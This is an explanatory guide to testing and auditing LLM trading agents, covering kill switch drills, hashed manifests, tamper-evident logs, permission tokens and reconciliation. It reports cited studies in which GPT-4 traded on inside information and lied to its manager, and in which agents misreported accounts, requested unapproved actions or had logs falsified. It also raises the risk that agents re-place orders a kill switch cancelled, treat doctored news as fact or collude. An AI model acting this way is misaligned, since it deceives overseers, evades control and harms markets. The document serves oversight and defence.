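News can also be faulty, sometimes because someone has tampered with it. Ren and colleagues describe a study that altered one day's headlines with hidden text and look-alike letters. Annual returns fell by 3.67 percentage points on average and by 17.70 in the worst case. In another study, 69% of invented news items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. A third study changed only how market data was presented, not the numbers, and the agents' pricing still shifted. Staff can easily repeat that test by sending the same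 figures in a different order or format.

*TradeTrap* (2025) tested LLM trading agents on historical US share prices, injecting faults into their market information, strategy, account records and order execution. A small disturbance in one part could spread through later decisions and lead to concentrated holdings, runaway exposure and large losses. Staff should therefore keep a test running after they repair the fault, and check what the agent has stored in its memory.

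Test scenarios should also include pressure to improve results. In a simulation by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023), GPT-4 traded on inside information under such pressure, then gave its manager a false reason for the trade.

### The kill switch drill

A kill switch drill should take place while the agent has several orders open, including one that is partly filled, and is preparing another. A drill on an idle agent proves very little. Someone who would have the authority to stop the agent in an emergency should trigger the switch, preferably without help from the developers.

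Staff use the broker's records to measure the time from when the person triggers the switch to the last cancellation. For the invented agent, this must be no more than 2 seconds. They then ask the broker for a list of open orders and confirm that it is empty. The agent's own list is poor evidence because it may be missing an order, and that fault could be the reason for the stop.

The agent should keep running for a while after the gateway cancels its orders. An LLM agent that finds its orders gone may treat this as a problem to solve and place them again, so the drill has to confirm that the gateway both cancels old orders and rejects new ones.

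Staff also need to record the positions that remain. An order may fill just before its cancellation arrives, so the final position can differ from the one shown when the person pressed the button. Cancelling every order can also remove the exit orders that protect those positions. The invented agent could still hold up to $100,000 of shares with no automatic protection, and the switch would prevent it from selling them. The drill should end with a named person showing how to reduce the position by another route.

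The drill is worth repeating with the agent's server frozen, and again with the broker connection down. A switch that runs on the same server as the agent may freeze with it. If the firm can't reach the broker electronically, it needs a telephone number that somebody answers, or an arrangement for the broker to cancel the firm's orders automatically when the connection drops. Restarting needs a test too, because an agent that reloads its old memory may try to restore the orders the firm has just cancelled.

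### What zero breaches proves

Suppose the invented agent sends 2,400 orders during its 60 days of paper trading and the broker's record shows no breaches. The breach rate may still be above zero. If each order has the same probability *p* of a breach, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in *n* orders is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives an upper limit for *p* at 95% confidence:

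(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This approximation is known as the rule of three. For 2,400 orders, the limit is 0.125%. At 40 orders a day, or 10,080 a year, that rate would mean about 12.6 breaches a year. The test can't rule out that many, although the true number could well be zero.

The calculation assumes that orders fail independently, but often they don't, because one corrupted memory or wrong setting can cause a whole series of breaches. If faults affect whole days rather than single orders, the evidence is 60 clean days instead of 2,400 clean orders, and the upper limit becomes 3/60, or 5% of days. That is 12.6 faulty days a year, the same number as the earlier limit on breaches, but each day could contain many breaches.

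The two annual figures match because both extrapolate from at most three events in 60 days. An agent that traded ten times as often would have a lower limit per order but the same limit per year. The firm would need about three years without a breach to bring the limit down to one a year.

A small number of drills provides even weaker evidence. Ten successful kill switch tests are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. This figure comes from the exact formula, because the approximation is too rough for so few tests.

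Scenario tests supply evidence about conditions that may never occur during the 60 days. Suppose a firm's price feed freezes four times a year, and an agent behaves correctly in 50 frozen-feed tests. By the rule of three, the agent's failure rate with a frozen feed is at most about 6%, so frozen feeds should cause no more than 0.24 failures a year, or roughly one every four years. One quarter of paper trading could not have shown this, but the firm still has to estimate from other records how often the feed freezes.

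The 50 tests must also differ from each other. Nandi and colleagues calculated their margins of error by market path because repeated runs on the same path are not independent. Fifty runs on the same afternoon's market data would show only that the agent handles that afternoon consistently.

The rule of three is most useful for misconduct that no control blocks. If a working gate rejects every oversized order, the broker's record will contain none, however many the agent attempts. The supervisor can get better evidence by testing the gate directly and applying the rule separately to the orders the agent attempts.

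### Agents at many firms

All these tests examine one firm's agent, usually in a market where the other traders follow a script. They don't assess the danger of many agents trading alike, which the CFTC's Michael Selig has raised. In a crisis, each agent could stay within its limits while their combined selling pushed the price down, giving all of them another reason to sell.

Jonathan Hall is a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the UK financial system as a whole. On 11 November 2026, he gave a speech called "Principals and Agents" to a workshop on quantitative finance (Bank of England, *Speeches*). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

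Agents can collude without exchanging messages. Two market-making agents might each learn that the other will match any better price it offers, and both might settle on prices that are worse for customers. Liquidity could also suffer if many agents stopped quoting at the same sign of trouble. A cautious firm might count its agent's withdrawal as a success in its own scenario test because the agent avoided a loss.

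Concern has grown within the Bank. Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that Hall told members of parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, but named herding as a possible one. By June 2026, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden thought trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. She added in *Agents of change* that this "could change quickly" and that agents responding alike could amplify volatility in a crisis. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee's November assessment examined the same problem across firms. The danger is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of its size because such agents have had limited use so far.

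Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes the Bank's scenario analysis and simulations, which focus on herding. The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*. Part of their research is on whether authorities should have circuit breakers or kill switches that could restrict or halt trading across a whole market.

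A firm can do a smaller version of this work. Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, had already considered how firms' use of AI models might threaten financial stability. Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis* reports that Hall recommended testing trading systems extensively in "multi-agent sandbox environments", simulated markets with many agents. A firm could fill one with copies of its own agent and agents built on other popular models, then see whether selling by some agents triggers more selling by others. It would still have to guess how common similar agents are elsewhere, because only regulators can find that out.

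## Fixing what was tested: manifests, hashes and signatures

Every test result applies to only one version of an agent. If someone changes the code, the instructions or a risk limit halfway through a test, the results come from two different systems, and the supervisor may approve a third that was never tested. To guard against this, a manifest lists every component of the tested system with its version and hash, so another person can check later whether the same components are still running.

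### What a hash does

A cryptographic hash function calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from a file of any size. The usual choice is SHA-256, a US government standard. Software normally displays a SHA-256 hash as 64 letters and digits. The same file gives the same hash on any computer, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

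Two people can check that their copies of a file are identical by each computing its SHA-256 hash and comparing the 64 characters. Neither has to send the file, which helps when a prompt is confidential. There are about 10^77 possible hashes, so two different files will not match by accident. No published method can produce two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Researchers have produced such pairs for older functions such as MD5 and SHA-1, so a manifest should name the function it uses.

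A supervisor can identify the entire tested system by quoting the manifest's hash, because the manifest contains the hashes of the other files. If someone edits the risk limits, the hash of the limits file changes, which changes a line in the manifest and therefore the manifest's own hash. The firm needs a fixed layout for the manifest, since reordering its lines or adding a space would also change the hash.

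Nobody can rebuild a file from its hash. The firm has to keep the files as well.

### Building the manifest

Staff outside the development team should build the manifest before the first day of paper trading:

1. Copy every file that determines the agent's behaviour into storage that the developers can't edit.
2. Compute the hash of each copy and list it with the component's name and version.
3. For anything they can't copy, record the most exact identifier available and state that there is no hash.
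4. Compute the hash of the finished list and have the supervisor sign it.

The table shows a short manifest for the invented agent, with only the first eight characters of each hash. All the details are invented except one, explained below.

| Component | Version or content | SHA-256 begins |
|---|---|---|
| Agent code | Release 1.4.2 | 7c1e09ab |
| Libraries | 83 packages, with exact versions | e25b7f30 |
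| Language model | The vendor's dated version name | None: the vendor hosts the model |
| Prompt file | Written strategy and instructions, version 9 | 3fa9c614 |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2 | b80d42e7 |
| Tools and permissions | Read prices and news; submit orders in 20 shares; no cash transfers | 51ce8a9f |
| Starting memory | Empty file | e3b0c442 |
| Data snapshot | Prices and news from the offline test | c47790d5 |
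| Risk limits | $100,000 of positions; $2,000 an order; 60 orders a day; one venue; $1,000 daily loss stop | 0d9b63fe |
| Criteria sheet | Five conditions, signed before day 1 | 96e1f20c |
| Whole manifest | All the lines above | a91f6d02 |

The hash of the starting memory is real. It is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file, which is always the same. Including it shows whether the agent began the trial with notes from earlier sessions.

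Some other manifest entries are easy to overlook. A new release of a mathematical library can change a calculation even if the firm's own code hasn't changed. Sampling settings such as temperature control the randomness in the model's choice of words, so they affect how much its decisions vary. The descriptions of the agent's tools also belong in the manifest because they form part of the language model's instructions. The data snapshot covers only the offline test. Live prices don't exist yet when staff build the manifest, so the decision log has to preserve them.

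If a component is missing, its line should stay in the manifest, because a supervisor can weigh only the gaps that are disclosed. In *FORESIGHT-9* (2026), a study of trading agents that adapt as they run, one agent's decisions cited ten formulas for which no file survived, and the published manifest marks all ten as missing.

### One changed line on day 41

Suppose the invented agent's prompt file contains this instruction: "Do not buy a share in the two trading days before the company reports results." On day 41 of the 60-day trial, a developer changes "Do not buy" to "Avoid buying". Staff compute the hashes again that day, as the criteria sheet requires, and get these results:

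| File | Manifest and day 40 | Day 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt file | 3fa9c614 | d6027be8 |
| Whole manifest, recomputed | a91f6d02 | 08c5f3b1 |

All the other hashes still match, so staff know which file to examine. They can find the edited line by comparing the new file with the copy they kept. The hashes don't show how important the edit is, since correcting a spelling mistake would have changed them just as much. This edit could easily matter, because nearly all of the agent's 20 companies report results during a 60-day trial. The supervisor will have to decide what the edit means for the pilot request.

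Small edits to a prompt can have effects that tests miss. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to make its coding agent, Claude Code, less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the agent's code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company's tests were too narrow to detect the 3% drop in quality. A hash comparison would have revealed the edit regardless of its effect.

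Staff should compute the daily hashes from the files the running agent has loaded. If they check only the copy in the code repository, they could miss an edit somebody made directly on the server.

### Attaching results to a version

The supervisor signs the manifest before the test results exist, so staff have to add the results afterwards and tie them to the right version. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this. AgentHub is a prototype registry where developers can publish agents for others to reuse. It stores each manifest in a standard layout under the manifest's hash, which publishers can sign. It records information that changes, such as whether an agent is active, deprecated, retired or revoked, in a separate append-only log, with a time and a reason for each entry.

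AgentHub keeps test results in evidence records. Each record names one version of an agent and the hash of its manifest. It also contains

- the method, such as the version of the test software;
- the inputs, including settings and random seeds;
- the outputs, with their hashes;
- optionally, a statement from a third party that has checked them.

In the invented example, a record of the first 40 days would cite manifest a91f6d02. Results from day 41 on would need a different record, so it would be hard to accidentally present the two versions' results as one 60-day trial.

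Pautsch and colleagues have tested how well AgentHub finds a suitable agent for a request, but not whether its evidence records prevent mistakes. *Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) reports a small test of a similar idea. Vibe-Trading is a system for building and running trading agents. It stores the settings and file hashes of each backtest and checks frozen input data against a manifest of hashes. Wu, Li and Huang wrote 24 claims about the results of two invented backtests. Eight claims were correct, eight gave a figure from the wrong backtest and eight gave a figure from neither.

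A check that only required each figure to appear somewhere in the stored results accepted all eight figures from the wrong backtest. The full check also required each figure to come from the backtest named in the claim, and it decided all 24 cases correctly. Two backtests are too few to estimate how often such mix-ups happen, but a developer with dozens of similar runs could easily copy a figure from the wrong one.

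### Hash chains

A manifest fixes files that should stay the same, whereas a log grows all day. A hash chain protects the entries already in the log. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) builds one by computing each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ and entry *i*).

The first entry uses a fixed starting word in place of an earlier hash. To verify the log, a program recalculates the hashes from the beginning and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

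Suppose the invented agent's log has 2,400 entries, one for each order, and somebody changes entry 1,000. The entry no longer matches its stored hash. If the person corrects that hash, entry 1,001 stops matching, and so on to the end of the log. But a person who can rewrite the whole file can recompute the 1,401 hashes from entry 1,000 onward in a fraction of a second, and the altered log then passes the check. Deleting the last few entries also leaves a valid, shorter chain.

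According to *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for AI agents, only a hash kept outside the log can expose a complete rewrite. The firm could have its software send the latest hash to risk staff every evening. If someone on day 55 rewrote an entry from day 41, the log would no longer match the 14 hashes that risk staff had received since then. The *aiAuthZ* chain covers the hash of each message instead of the encrypted message itself, so the operator can erase old confidential messages and still verify the log.

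### Signatures and timestamps

Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone doesn't show who approved a file. A digital signature adds that information. The supervisor has a private key, which nobody else should have, and a public key, which can be shared with anyone. Software uses the private key to sign the manifest's hash. An auditor can then use the public key to confirm that the signature came from the matching private key and that the hash has not changed since.

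The signature's value depends on who can use the private key. If the key is stored on the agent's server, a developer or even the agent could sign a new manifest in the supervisor's name. The signature also can't show that the supervisor read the files.

An independent timestamp adds evidence that the file existed by a certain date. The firm sends only the file's hash to an outside timestamping service, so the service never sees the file. The service returns a signed token containing the hash and the time, usually in the format set by the internet standard RFC 3161. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, periodically combines the hashes of a batch of log records into one and timestamps the result. A planned addition is the use of "qualified" timestamps from approved European providers. EU law presumes these timestamps are accurate unless someone shows otherwise.

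This helps only if the service is independent of the firm. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a log that a firm runs for itself can make tampering visible, but an outsider still has to trust the firm.

A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain time, although the file could be much older. If the criteria sheet has a timestamp from before day 1, nobody wrote it after seeing the results. However, developers could timestamp five different sheets and later present only the one whose criteria the agent met. The supervisor can prevent this by signing only one sheet and citing it in the manifest.

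### Checking each step: QuantHarness

The daily check on the invented agent finds a changed file after the agent has already used it. Software can instead refuse to continue with a file that nobody approved. *Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents QuantHarness, which does this while an LLM agent turns a written request into a backtested trading strategy.

The agent works through fixed stages. It writes down how it interprets the request, sets out the trading rules, confirms that the data it needs exist, and then writes the code. Other software validates the code and runs a backtest. A reviewer called the Judge, which can be fixed rules or a language model, then recommends accepting the strategy, returning it to an earlier stage or stopping.

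In QuantHarness, a stage can only propose the next step. A separate program called a guard checks that the workflow allows that step and that the required files and evidence exist, then approves or rejects the proposal without changing anything. QuantHarness updates the stage and releases the new files for later use only after approval. The agent sees only the tools meant for its current stage, and the system checks its permission again at every call.

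Mao and colleagues follow one strategy from request to acceptance. The strategy bought shares whose 20-day average price was above their 60-day average. Its code passed 19 validation checks, and the backtest produced 641 orders. The Judge, which uses fixed rules, accepted the strategy because it had passed both steps and had traded. The rules did not require a profit.

QuantHarness then froze the strategy by copying nine files and recording the SHA-256 hash of each. The files were the interpreted request, the trading rules, the plan, the code, a description of the code, the validation report, the backtest report, the summary of evidence given to the Judge, and the Judge's report. The hash of the frozen code matched the one recorded during the backtest, so the accepted code had produced the results. The price data and tables of trades stayed outside the frozen package, linked to it through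 the reports and their manifests. A firm that copied this design would have to preserve the price data and trade tables too.

In that run, QuantHarness computed the nine hashes only when it froze the files. If someone had edited a report after the Judge approved it, the frozen hash would have matched the edited report. An optional "commitment seal" detects such edits by recording the hashes of the approved files and checking them again just before freezing.

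The researchers tested the seal on 30 tasks. In 14 of them, they added a comment to the code after the Judge had approved it, which changed the hash but not the strategy's trades. QuantHarness refused to freeze any of the 14 with the hash check on, but froze them all under the old approval with it off. It froze the 16 unchanged strategies in both cases. A properly connected check was bound to catch the changed hashes, so the test mainly confirms that the programmers had connected it properly.

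In another test on the 30 tasks, the LLM agent could save time by building a dataset before the plan for its data was approved, or it could wait. It asked to build early in 22 tasks. The guard blocked every request, but without this check all 22 went ahead. In a third test, the agent's history included outdated and rejected decisions. The agent acted on one of them in 11 of 30 tasks when it had to work out which decisions still applied, and in none when QuantHarness supplied only the current ones.

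### The 97 tasks

For the main comparison, Mao and colleagues gave QuantHarness and four general coding agents the same 97 requests for strategies that trade Chinese shares. All five systems used the language model GPT-5.5. To succeed, a strategy had to run, meet every explicit requirement in the request and leave evidence from the run that it had met them. Two other language models judged whether each strategy met the requirements, and a third settled disagreements that could affect the result.

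| System | Strategy ran | Task succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| QuantHarness | 96 of 97 | 88 of 97 (90.7%) |
| SWE-agent | 91 | 82 (84.5%) |
| Codex CLI | 89 | 79 (81.4%) |
| Aider | 92 | 77 (79.4%) |
| OpenHands | 82 | 72 (74.2%) |

For a supervisor, the gap between the two columns matters more than the ranking. Aider produced 92 strategies that ran, but 15 of them failed the stricter test, usually because they did not demonstrably meet a requirement.

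In six of QuantHarness's nine unsuccessful tasks, the only problem was missing evidence. One strategy was supposed to hold cash when no share passed its filters. The code looked correct, but nobody could identify a day in the backtest when it had been needed. A trading firm could supply the missing evidence with a scenario test.

Each system attempted each task only once, so luck could account for some of QuantHarness's six-task lead over SWE-agent. The researchers also designed the set of tasks, and the strategies traded only shares and never sold short. The results are reasonable evidence that a staged process helps, but weak evidence of how much it would help with another model or market.

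Despite careful development, QuantHarness's strategies lost an average of 3.27% a year in ten open-ended daily trading tasks, though this was still the best result of the six systems compared. Its strategies made small average gains in two sets of five tasks that used machine-learning models.

### Can another person use the record?

Mao and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could work from QuantHarness's records. They used 44 records from the test of the seal, including 14 in which an altered strategy was blocked and 14 in which it got through. The auditor, another copy of GPT-5.5, had to find items such as the validation report and the approved code, and give the location and hash of each. The researchers then used what it found to try to repeat the validation and backtest, and to work out whether QuantHarness should have frozen the strategy.

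| What the auditor received | Items found correctly | Records replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files with descriptive names, links and an index | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files without that organisation | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The first arrangement had an extra advantage because the auditor could make only 12 calls to its search tools, and only the indexed records let it look up several items in one call. With more time, it would probably have found more in the unorganised files. A replay was also impossible if even one required file was missing. Even so, an evidence pack of correctly hashed files can be nearly useless to a supervisor who has an afternoon to review it and no index.

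A replay counted as successful if the validation and backtest reached the same outcome, even if the trades differed. The replay did not repeat the Judge's review.

### What hashes do not prove

Wu and colleagues state two of the main limits of hashes in their appendix. A matching hash shows that a file is the same as the one recorded, but not that the provider's data was correct or that the file's date is genuine. A snapshot containing a wrong price from the provider will still match its hash, and anyone can write a file today, date it last month and compute a valid hash for it.

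The Vibe-Trading trials include an example of the first problem. In two tasks, an agent had to calculate option prices and related figures. The saved numbers were correct, but both reports presented the value an option loses per day as its loss per year. The hashes of those reports would match, but a reader who relied on the reports would still get the rate of loss wrong.

A hash chain can't stop software from recording something false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the coding agent Aider so that it falsified its own log as it ran. In 14 runs Aider left out a reply from the language model, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

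Omissions also occur without tampering. When a model sent several tool requests at once, an unmodified version of SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the records of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5 looked complete but lacked requests the model had made.

Designers of logging systems describe this limit differently. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches its log. *Mandato* says that an auditor can verify completeness, but a chain with outside timestamps allows this only for records that the software wrote. To find an event that the software never recorded, an auditor needs an account from someone else, such as the broker.

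### The vendor's model

The invented manifest identifies its most important component, the language model, only by a version name, and the system behind that name can change. Hashing the model's replies would not help, because they vary even when the model stays the same.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 hosted models from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave for the first piece of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one change during a 60-day trial is nearly one in five.

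Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The researchers found none in OpenAI's 19 hosted models over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a rate as high as about 0.43 changes per model per year, or a 10% chance of a change in a given model over 60 trading days. They counted only large shifts, so smaller ones may have gone unnoticed. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

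Behaviour can change without a new model. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, infrastructure faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to one model went to servers set up for a different purpose. Anthropic's own tests did not capture the problem users were reporting.

Staff could run a check like that of Chauvin and colleagues alongside the daily hashes. It would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices the researchers assumed, but only 23% of the hosted models they tried returned the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a method that needs only the model's replies. It searches for prompts where a tiny change in the model greatly alters how often each answer appears, then sends each one repeatedly. With either method, the supervisor could learn roughly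 when something changed, but not what.

A firm that needs stronger evidence can run an open-weight model on its own servers. It can then hash the model file like any other component, and nobody outside the firm can replace the model during the trial.

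## Recording what the agent did: logs, reconciliation and replay

The decision log is a time-stamped record of what the agent received, decided, sent and was permitted to do. Reviewers need it to find out why the agent bought a particular share, because the manifest only identifies the agent that ran. A good log lets someone who was not there reconstruct any order without relying on the agent or its developers.

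### What the log must hold

The table shows a log entry for one order by the invented agent. All the details are invented.

| Part of the entry | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Price of $198.85, arrived 10:41:59; two news articles, with their feeds, publication times and arrival times | Data gateway |
| Retrieved memory | Note from day 19: "Margins are improving", with a link to its source | Agent's memory store |
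| Model and configuration | Manifest a91f6d02; the vendor's dated version name | Firm's software |
| Stated reason | "Margins are improving and the price has dipped"; 80% confident | The agent |
| Permission | Limits check passed at 10:42:10 | Control software |
| Order | Buy 10 shares at up to $199, sent 10:42:11, with an identifier | Firm's gateway |
| Fill | 10 shares at $198.90, 10:42:12 | Broker simulator |
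| Human intervention | None | Firm's approval system |

The log should record both when each article was published and when it reached the agent. An article published at 10:40 that reached the agent at 10:43 can't have influenced an order sent at 10:42. If no one approved the order, the last line should contain "None", because a blank could also mean the software failed to record an approval.

The links between log entries matter as much as the entries. Ren and colleagues describe a fictional Nvidia trade in which an agent stores a belief based on a doctored headline on Day 1, then relies on it for purchases on Days 3 and 5. If the log links each belief to its source, and each order to the beliefs the agent retrieved for it, a reviewer can start from the headline and find both purchases. None of the agent designs in their survey records which later decisions relied on which belief.

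The log should also include decisions not to trade. *FIDES-Live* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) audited ten language models that traded with simulated money. Of the models' 7,052 valid decisions about cryptocurrency, 219 (3%) contained an order. A log of orders alone would have left out the other 97%, including any occasion when a model should have sold and did nothing.

### Which entries to trust

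Ren and colleagues rank evidence by who produced it, whether anyone has tested it and who could have altered it. From weakest to strongest, their levels are:

1. the agent's own explanation and stated confidence;
2. internal records, such as logs of orders, tool calls and memory;
3. repeat runs and stress tests;
4. inspection of the model's internal workings;
5. records from a broker, an exchange or a public blockchain.

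In one set of financial classification tasks covered by the survey, the inputs listed as important in the models' explanations did not match the ones that drove their answers. The agent's explanation is still worth keeping because a reviewer can check it against the agent's inputs and find problems, such as an explanation that cites improving margins when the article reports falling ones.

Broker records are the most trustworthy but cover the least. They can confirm that the agent bought 10 shares at $198.90, but they contain nothing about the note that led to the purchase. In paper trading, their trustworthiness also depends on who runs the simulator, because if the firm runs it, the broker records are internal records too.

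Ren and colleagues also checked whether published studies keep the records needed to reconstruct a decision. They looked for five: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from the order to its intent or authorisation, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. No study keeps more than three. Reasoning and inputs are the most common, while order links and records of human intervention are rare.

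One person did this coding, often from summaries, so the details are provisional. The finding is also about research systems, which seldom have to satisfy an auditor, and trading firms may record more. But a firm that builds its agent from a published design will probably have to add much of the logging itself.

### Tying an order to a permission

A log may show that an order passed a check without showing that the agent sent the same order afterwards. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, propose a design in which the language model can suggest a trade but has no power to carry it out. It works in four steps:

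1. The agent writes a structured proposal, such as "buy 10 shares at up to $199 on this venue". The proposal also identifies the agent, the person who answers for it and the version of the firm's policy.
2. Separate software with fixed rules checks the proposal against the agent's limits and any approvals it needs. It records a reason code and either refuses the proposal or issues a token.
3. The token contains the proposal's hash, an expiry time and a single-use number.
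4. The software that connects to the broker checks that the token is genuine, current and unused and that it matches the order. It then sends the order and marks the token as used.

If the agent changes the quantity from 10 to 100 after the check, the hash no longer matches. If it sends the order twice, the second attempt fails because the first used up the token. The log stores the reason code, which records why the firm's software allowed the order, separately from the agent's explanation, which is only its own account of why it proposed the trade.

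Gong and colleagues tested the design on 48 scripted cases from four areas of finance, including 36 unauthorised actions and eight valid ones. A system that gave the agent direct access carried out all 36 unauthorised actions. A second system, which checked the rules in the agent's own workflow, carried out 20 of them, including actions altered after the check and actions sent twice. The separated design carried out none, and all three systems accepted the eight valid actions.

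No language model took part, and the result follows largely from how the researchers built the three systems. The test confirms that the mechanism works but can't show how often a real agent would attempt something unauthorised. A token also doesn't show that a trade was sensible. The purchases that followed the doctored Nvidia headline were within the agent's limits, so they could have received valid tokens.

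### The six unmatched orders

Reconciliation compares the agent's records with the broker's. Staff pair the orders by identifier, then compare the share, direction, quantity, price and time in each pair. They do the same for the fills. Finally, they check that the fills explain the change in the account:

cash after = cash before − purchases + sales − fees

shares after = shares before + shares bought − shares sold

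For example, if the invented agent had $40,000 in cash before its purchase on day 23, it should have $38,011 afterwards, less any fee. Staff have to check the agent's log against the broker's records and the broker's records against the log, because the first check alone would not find orders that the log missed. Comparing totals is not enough, since six missing orders could cancel out six extra ones.

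In the invented example, the agent's log contains 2,400 simulated orders from the 60 days of paper trading. Six of them, or 0.25%, have no match in the broker simulator's records. The criteria sheet allows no unmatched orders. The table lists the likely causes.

| Possible cause | What staff would find |
|---|---|
| A pre-trade control blocked the order, but the agent logged it as sent | A rejection in the gateway's own log |
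| The connection failed before the order arrived | A connection error and no acknowledgement |
| The simulator rejected the order, and its report lists only accepted orders | A rejection among the simulator's original messages |
| The software resent the order with a new identifier | An unmatched order for the same share and quantity in the simulator's records |
| The two systems use different time zones | A match in the file for the day before or after |
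| The agent logged an order it never submitted | No outgoing message at the gateway |

The timing of the six orders should narrow the search. Six unmatched orders in a row would suggest a single outage of about an hour at the agent's usual pace. If the orders came from six different weeks, the fault is probably still there and would continue into the pilot.

Staff also need to check how the agent recorded these orders in its own book. If it recorded six unfilled purchases of $2,000 each as filled, the book would show $12,000 of shares it did not have. The reverse error is more dangerous, because if purchases filled at the broker but never reached the agent's book, a check that relied on that book could let the agent exceed its $100,000 position limit.

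The criterion on limits uses the broker's order record, so a finding of no breaches would cover only the 2,394 orders in that record. Staff would have to check the six unmatched orders separately.

Someone needs to be responsible for each unexplained mismatch. In the design by Gong and colleagues, the record of an open mismatch includes its age, when staff must escalate it, whether the firm has set money aside for it, and who may write it off. Once staff find the cause, they should add a correcting entry and leave the original in place. If they overwrite the original, a later reviewer will see a perfect match and won't learn of the fault.

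Labelling such corrections lets a reader separate them from the agent's own actions. The Hygentra data published by Naja and colleagues include a reason for every exit from a position. Of the 2,627 exits, 323 came from reconciliation jobs, events at the trading venue or the end of a run rather than from the agent's exit rules.

Other gaps in the same data, such as the missing position sizes, are harder to repair. Hygentra's list of agents and its table of trades also differ by 19 positions, and Naja and colleagues had to exclude 217 rows with no closing date. But every trade they analysed includes its opening stop, so they could test whether losses stayed within the stops. Before deciding what to log, a firm should therefore list the questions it will want to answer.

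### When reports and accounts disagree

Two recent audits compared what LLM agents reported with what happened in their accounts. Tian and colleagues examined 7,609 account-rounds of simulated trading at real prices. Each round consisted of one decision, its execution and the agent's report on the result. In the 7,299 cryptocurrency rounds, 97.35% of the decisions that could be scored were valid, compared with 90.81% of the reports, even though each agent had the execution record when it wrote its report.

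DeepSeek V3.2 had the largest gap between valid decisions (98.73%) and accurate reports (14.33%). One of its reports gave the correct cash, account value and holdings but listed two filled orders in a round that had none. Another gave the number of filled orders as 1,584,655,368.

Many of the 668 failures were less worrying than they sound, because 397 of the reports were empty, cut off or in a format the software couldn't read. The other 271 were readable but failed the checks on their contents. A firm can avoid both problems by having ordinary software write the account report from the broker's data.

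The account balances matched the recorded fills in all 7,609 rounds, so the bookkeeping was consistent. However, the researchers' own simulator produced the fills, which makes the match weaker evidence than agreement with an outside broker's records would be.

Tian and colleagues also checked whether agents kept promises about their accounts, such as holding a minimum share in cash. In cryptocurrency rounds with orders, agents broke 105 of 281 promises. In 94 of those 105 cases, a pre-trade control had rejected the orders, so the account never changed as the agent intended. A reviewer whose log left out the rejections would probably blame the agents for ignoring their promises.

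In the second audit, *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models trade ten Chinese shares in a simulator, producing 3,198 decisions. The researchers found at least one gap at 73% of the 1,070 points where they examined trades, a more alarming headline figure than the first audit's. Most were gaps in evidence, in which the agent distorted a source, overlooked an important fact or gave a reason that the reviewers couldn't verify.

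Disagreements between the agents' reports or orders and the resulting accounts were much less common. These execution gaps occurred at 0% to 25% of the points examined, depending on the model. Qwen3 235B had the highest rate. Its description of the trades did not match the account at a quarter of the points, and checking only that a report existed would have missed all of these errors because the model produced a valid report every time.

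Many of the models in both audits were well behind the best available by late 2026, so the rates they found may not apply to a new agent. A supervisor can still use the same method by asking staff to compare a sample of the agent's reports with the broker's records and to classify each failure as a wrong figure, an unreadable report or an unsupported reason.

### Replaying a decision

An auditor can use reconciliation to establish what the agent did, and replay to test whether it would do the same again. To replay a decision, the auditor restores the configuration, memory and data as they were at the time, runs the agent again and compares the result with the log.

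The agent's tools make replay harder. If the agent searches for news during a replay, it should get the results it got originally, since a new search could return later articles. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) points out that a list of saved responses is not enough, because the agent may make a request it did not make the first time. The auditor needs a rule for these requests, such as stopping the replay and noting where it diverged. The simulated account must also return to its original state before each replay.

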